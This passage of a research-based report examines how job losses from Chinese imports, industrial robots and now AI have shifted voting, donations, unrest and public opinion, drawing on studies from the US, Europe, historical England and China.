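| Campaign donations from left-wing donors, 2002–2010 | +35% |
| Campaign donations from right-wing donors, 2002–2010 | +23% |
| Campaign donations from moderate donors, 2002–2010 | +12%, not statistically significant |
| Chance of electing a conservative Republican to Congress, 2002–2010 | +14.6 points |
| Chance of electing a moderate Democrat to Congress, 2002–2010 | −7.7 points |
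| Republican share of the presidential vote, 2000–2016 | +1.0 point |

Donations became more polarized, with both ends of the political spectrum gaining relative to the middle. Election results mostly shifted to the right. Conservative Republicans gained in counties with a non-Hispanic white majority, but liberal Democrats gained in the others, where by 2016 their chance of winning was 21.5 percentage points higher in the more exposed places. Moderate Democrats lost ground in both groups of counties.

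Republicans won more seats in Congress even though their overall share of the vote hardly changed. They gained votes in competitive districts, while Democrats gained votes in safe ones. For example, if Republicans rise from 49 to 51 percent in one district and fall from 30 to 28 percent in another, they gain a seat while their average vote stays the same.

Autor and colleagues call their evidence of a political realignment "strong though not definitive". That seems right, because several of their estimates, including the one for presidential elections, are only marginally significant, and splitting the data by race makes chance findings more likely.

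A one-point shift in the vote rarely decides a presidential election, but Donald Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than one point each in 2016. Autor and colleagues calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won all three states, and the presidency, if Chinese imports had grown half as much. They assumed that imports affected the election only by changing local vote shares.

### Why the same shock can help different parties

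Yi Che and four other economists found that voters initially shifted toward Democratic candidates for Congress in counties more exposed to a 2000 change in US policy that made low tariffs on Chinese goods permanent. They attribute this to Democrats being more likely at the time to support limits on imports and help for displaced workers. Their analysis of presidential elections also found losses for Republicans. Autor and colleagues do not think that analysis directly contradicts their own, because it covers an earlier period, from 1992 to 2008, and includes elections in which a sitting president was running.

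The two sets of results are consistent if voters wanted someone who would act on their problem. Autor and colleagues cite James Feigenbaum and Andrew Hall, who found that import competition made members of Congress more likely to vote for protectionist bills. The effect was equally large in safe Democratic and safe Republican seats, and about twice as large in competitive ones.

Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig studied elections in 15 western European countries between 1988 and 2007 and found that regions more exposed to Chinese imports moved toward nationalist and radical-right parties. Surveys of individual voters showed the same pattern. People seemed to respond to what was happening to their region, not only to their own risk of losing a job. Because many people who keep their jobs also react, a regionally concentrated shock matters more politically than its share of national job losses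 suggests.

Voters care about why jobs disappear. The political scientist Yotam Margalit found that American voters punished sitting presidents considerably more for local job losses caused by foreign competition than for other local job losses. Comparing AI job losses with normal churn by number alone treats all layoffs as politically equal. It is not known whether voters will treat AI more like foreign competition or more like an ordinary business failure.

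### Robots and the radical right

Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found that in the 2016 presidential election, Trump did better in local labor markets where employers had adopted more industrial robots, even after they accounted for trade and other explanations. They calculated that Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin if exposure to robots had not grown in the years just before the election.

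Both this calculation and the one about Chinese imports could be right. When three states decide an election by less than a point each, many separate causes can each change the result, even if none explains much of the total vote.

Studies of regions cannot show which people changed their votes. Suppose robots let a factory expand, and its engineers earn more while its machine operators lose their jobs. If the engineers become happier with the government and the operators angrier, the region's average support for the government may hardly change. Massimo Anelli, Colantone and Stanig found that regional averages hid patterns of this kind.

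They therefore measured individuals' exposure to robots, using data from 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. A person's current occupation is a poor guide to exposure, because someone who lost a factory job to a robot may now drive a taxi. The researchers instead estimated which jobs people of the same background would have held before robots spread. They combined this with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast each country adopted robots. More exposed people were more likely to support the radical right, even after the researchers accounted for attitudes to immigration, traditional values and fear of losing status.

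*Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, 2026) notes that populist parties mostly directed anger about earlier automation at trade, offshoring and immigration. AI could likewise change politics without becoming a major campaign issue, which would make its influence hard to recognize.

### Job loss and the fear of decline

Sirus Dehdari studied layoff notices in Sweden, which are closer to actual job loss than measures of exposure. The radical-right Sweden Democrats gained votes where more low-skilled, Swedish-born workers received notices. The gains were larger in areas with many low-skilled immigrants, which suggests that some voters feared competition for the remaining jobs. The study relied mainly on local election results, so it cannot establish whether the people who received notices changed their votes or their neighbors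 did.

Thomas Kurer followed European workers in routine jobs over several years and found that many who turned to the populist right still had their jobs and had not become poor, but their occupations were losing social status. Unemployment often leads people to want more generous benefits or to stop voting, whereas someone who keeps a declining job may be more attracted to a party that promises to restore an older social order. Petrova and colleagues similarly found that workers whose expected lifetime earnings fall are more likely to support populists.

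If Kurer is right, the number of layoffs is a poor measure of political risk. When an insurer stops hiring claims processors and replaces a tenth of those who remain, the rest can see that the same may happen to them. That threat may affect how they vote, even though they do not appear in any count of displaced workers.

### How much of the shift is economic

Many political scientists think culture explains support for radical-right parties better than economics does. These parties also attract voters who have suffered no economic loss, and opposition to immigration usually predicts support for them better than income does. Diana Mutz surveyed the same Americans in 2012 and 2016 and found that changes in their finances did little to explain who moved toward Trump. Worries about the standing of their social group and country explained more. The sociologist Stephen Morgan reanalyzed the data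 and disputed her conclusion, partly because economic interests and worries about status are hard to separate.

Economic losses could also make cultural conflicts worse. Autor and colleagues describe models in which an economic shock leads people to identify less with their class and more with their nation or ethnic group. A furniture worker who once voted as a union member might start voting as a white Southerner. This could explain why the same imports helped conservatives in mostly white counties and liberals elsewhere. Competition for shrinking public budgets could also explain the split, and Autor and colleagues cannot tell which explanation is right.

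The effects are also modest. A one-point shift in the presidential vote between more and less exposed places is far too small to account for the rise of populism. Margalit has argued that economic insecurity can have a real effect on populist voting and still explain only a small share of it. The evidence therefore supports treating job loss as one cause among several, but it is a weak basis for predicting that a given number of AI layoffs will bring a particular party to power.

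### When displacement led to violence

In August 1830, farm laborers in Kent began destroying threshing machines. Threshing separates grain from straw, and doing it by hand gave many laborers most of their winter work. Over the following months, the unrest spread across southern and eastern England. Rioters broke machines, burned barns and haystacks, and sent farmers threatening letters signed "Captain Swing", an invented name.

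Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth used farm advertisements in newspapers to trace where threshing machines had spread, and found more riots in the parishes that had them. Large grain farms might have explained both the machines and the riots, so they also used differences in soil. Heavy soils suited wheat, and parishes with more of them adopted more machines for reasons unrelated to how discontented the laborers already were. The results still suggested that the machines were an important cause of the riots.

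The same technology led to less rioting where laborers could find other work nearby, and to more where landowners had enclosed common land, which had left the poor with less to live on.

The riots did not bring down the state, and courts hanged some of the rioters and transported hundreds to Australia. But Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that areas close to riots became more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831, and Parliament extended the vote the following year. Most of the laborers could not vote and had few peaceful ways to apply pressure. Workers displaced by AI in a democracy have elections, courts and unemployment insurance, so the English case is weak evidence that they would riot.

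Cases where job loss helped bring down a democracy are rarer still and involve far larger shocks. Around 30 percent of German workers were unemployed in 1932, a year before Hitler took power. Autor and colleagues cite research showing that far-right movements did better in European countries where the Great Depression lasted longer. Yet unemployed Germans turned more to the Communists than to the Nazis, according to Gary King and colleagues. The Nazis gained more among people such as shopkeepers and small farmers, who were poor but at little risk of unemployment. Germany also had a weak constitution, private armies and a recent defeat in war, so unemployment alone does not explain the collapse of its democracy.

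### Whether welfare softens the response

Margalit's study gives some evidence that compensating workers weakens the political reaction to job loss. American voters reacted less strongly to job losses from trade where the government had approved more of the affected workers for training and income support. In Britain, Thiemo Fetzer found that cuts to welfare benefits after 2010 increased support for the UK Independence Party and for leaving the European Union.

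*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) cites work by Jane Gingrich finding that generous welfare did little to reduce the political backlash to earlier automation. One explanation is that benefits replace income but do not restore a person's standing or sense of purpose.

Jacobs tested how much people value the rewards of work other than pay and benefits in a survey, supported by Google DeepMind, of 8,234 adults in the United States, Britain, Denmark and India. About a quarter of the workers he classified valued their jobs mainly for pay and benefits. The rest cared more about purpose, social contact or status. Most people said they would leave their job for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, but a fifth said they would refuse even 120 percent of their salary.

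The respondents were answering a hypothetical question, and they might value money more if they actually lost a job. The group that cared most about status was also willing to leave for the least money, apparently because many of its members planned to start a business or find a better job. So a displaced manager with a guaranteed income and good prospects might not have to choose between status and money.

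The findings are consistent if cutting support causes anger but providing it only partly prevents anger. Benefits would then be worthwhile politically as well as economically, but not a reliable defense against populism. Helping people into another respected job might do more, though there is little direct evidence for this.

### What Americans think about AI and jobs

Americans are more worried about AI than the number of layoffs would suggest. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average US worker sees a 20 percent chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. If that were accurate, about 32 million people would lose their jobs to AI. At the 2026 average of 13,000 a month, employers would announce about 312,000 AI-related cuts over the same period, or roughly 1 percent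 of that number. AI is improving quickly, so the fear may prove less exaggerated than this comparison implies, but it can influence voters either way.

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that in a late September poll of 2,140 adults, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and only 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. Majorities of both parties, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans, thought it was too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults wanted the government to give high priority to protecting workers.

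Neither party has much of an advantage on the issue. In the same poll, 23 percent trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 21 percent trusted Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. This leaves an opening for an outsider who campaigns against AI, but it also means voters with the same worry may support different parties.

Young people are especially skeptical. According to Gallup (2026), the share of adults under 30 who trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 30 to 20 percent between 2025 and 2026, while the share with no trust at all rose from 29 to 41 percent. Expectations also differ by income. In a poll for a liberal group, described in Semafor's *AI exacerbates class divide, progressive poll shows*, four in ten people earning at least $100,000 expected AI to improve their jobs, compared with 19 percent of those earning under $50,000.

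### Experiments and surveys on AI and political attitudes

Telling people that AI will replace workers seems to weaken their faith in democracy. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (2026) describes experiments with 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States. Participants who read that AI would replace labor reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and less willingness to get involved in decisions about AI than those who read that it would create jobs. A survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries found a similar association.

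The experiments randomly assigned what people read, so they are good evidence that the message caused the difference. But they measured attitudes just after a single message, while in real life people hear competing claims for years. Lower political engagement also suggests withdrawal rather than revolt.

Using AI may affect people differently from reading about it. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in Britain. Those who had tried generative AI felt no more at risk and viewed the technology more favorably, but they still became more supportive of progressive social policy. Support for a safety net therefore does not seem to depend on feeling personally at risk.

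So far, worry about AI has no clear link to populist voting. In Jacobs's four-country survey, people who thought AI was likely to replace their own job were not significantly more likely to support right-wing or populist parties. They took a somewhat more positive view of AI's effect on politics, perhaps because many expected AI to create work in their industry. People who expected AI to harm jobs across their industry viewed its effect on politics much more negatively, and in Britain they were more likely to consider the political system rigged. The survey cannot show whether worry about jobs causes distrust or people who already distrust the system worry more.

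Beliefs about AI are also associated with different parties in different countries. Borwein and colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians in November 2023 and grouped them by what they expected AI to do. The largest group, at 37.5 percent, thought it would replace workers' skills, lower wages and make products worse while companies profited. Another 33.5 percent thought it would mostly make workers better at their jobs. The pessimists were more likely than these optimists to have voted for Trump in the United States and for the left-wing New Democrats in Canada. The pessimists were also more supportive of taxing AI, regulating it and reducing immigration.

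These votes were from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so beliefs about generative AI cannot have caused them. The results show which voters a party could try to win over with an anti-AI message, but not whether such a message would work.

Few parties have tried to address job loss from AI. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) analyzed about 1.5 million speeches in 33 parliaments from 2023 to 2026 and found that fewer than 1 percent dealt with AI and work. Of the responses politicians proposed, 55 percent were to promote or invest in AI, 22 percent to regulate or restrict it, 21 percent to provide training, and only 2 percent to offer compensation. Radical-left parties were the most in favor of restrictions. Radical-right parties mostly treated AI as an opportunity, although earlier automation had helped them win votes.

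AI has not yet become a strongly polarizing issue. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to investigate why, and found widespread pessimism about jobs but limited knowledge of the subject. Politicians may find it easier to shape opinions that people hold without much knowledge. AI could quickly become more polarizing if layoffs rise, since parties have changed position on trade before.

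### China's caution about the pace of adoption

The Chinese government has started to treat the speed of AI adoption as an employment risk. In October 2026, the General Office of the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines on AI and jobs. According to Farquharson's translation in *China's AI Jobs Problem* (2026), they urge local authorities to be cautious about how widely and quickly employers adopt AI in labor-intensive industries. Official documents had discussed the risk before, but Farquharson considers it new for such a senior body to call so clearly for slower adoption.

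China's guidelines encourage companies to warn affected employees in advance and help them move to new roles, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026). They prioritize using AI where workers are scarce or conditions are dangerous. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) reports that the government also plans to monitor employment risks and provide early warnings. China still wants AI to spread widely, and the guidelines aim to use it to create jobs.

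Chinese leaders have reason to fear unrest, since tens of thousands of laid-off state workers protested in Daqing and Liaoyang in 2002. But the official summary does not mention unrest, and there are other good reasons for caution. Farquharson reports that many Chinese economists worry about a cycle in which displaced workers spend less, companies sell less, and employers then replace more workers to cut costs.

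Public anger does not seem to be the immediate problem in China. Associated Press' *His boss asked if AI could replace human coders* (2026) quotes a Beijing analyst who sees far less hostility to AI there than elsewhere, even though the same report describes a programmer losing a job along with about 160 other people. China's policy is therefore evidence that a powerful government takes the pace of displacement seriously, however large ordinary job turnover is, but not that instability is close.

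### Whether educated workers would respond differently

Most of the workers in the trade and robot studies were in manufacturing, and many had no degree. AI threatens the jobs of more graduates and city dwellers, whose politics are different. In Jacobs's survey, graduates had about 40 percent lower odds than others of intending to vote for a right-wing or populist party, after adjusting for income, age and other traits. Displaced graduates might therefore move left, as voters in many nonwhite areas did after the China shock. This is conjecture, because no country has yet had enough displaced graduates to test it.

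The current political views of workers exposed to AI may not last. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* finds that western Europeans in occupations more exposed to AI lean toward the mainstream right and are less supportive of redistribution. This may be because they expect AI to make them more productive. A tax lawyer who expects to benefit from AI has little reason to want higher taxes, but she might change her mind if her firm dismissed her.

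Geography could limit the effect of AI job loss on American elections. Educated, AI-exposed workers are concentrated in large cities, many of which vote heavily Democratic. If a Democratic candidate there wins by 50 points, even a large swing wouldn't change which party wins, though it might change which kind of Democrat wins the primary. Chinese imports changed more seats because they also affected competitive districts. However, educated people vote and donate more than average, and they can more easily get the attention of politicians and journalists.

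Organized workers can also act without waiting for an election. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for almost five months in 2023 and won limits on how studios use AI. American dockworkers struck in 2024, partly over automation. These strikes disrupted industries rather than governments, and the workers negotiated before machines had replaced most of them. Few office workers at private American companies belong to a union, so most could not do the same soon.

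Peter Turchin argues that societies become unstable when they produce many more ambitious, educated people than they have positions for, because some of the disappointed turn against the system and lead other discontented people. AI could increase the number of disappointed people by removing entry-level professional jobs. *From Aspiration to Disillusion?* (Inglese, 2025) proposes a milder version, in which students who expect worse careers lose faith that effort will be rewarded and move toward protest parties.

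Both ideas are plausible, but neither has been shown to apply to AI. Inglese presents untested hypotheses, and Turchin's theory rests largely on historical societies where war, disease and state debt were also factors. A surplus elite is also hard to define in advance. For example, a graduate who wanted to be a lawyer and becomes a well-paid hospital manager may be disappointed without becoming a revolutionary. China could provide an early test. Farquharson reports that job opportunities for its graduates are shrinking while the number of graduates keeps growing.
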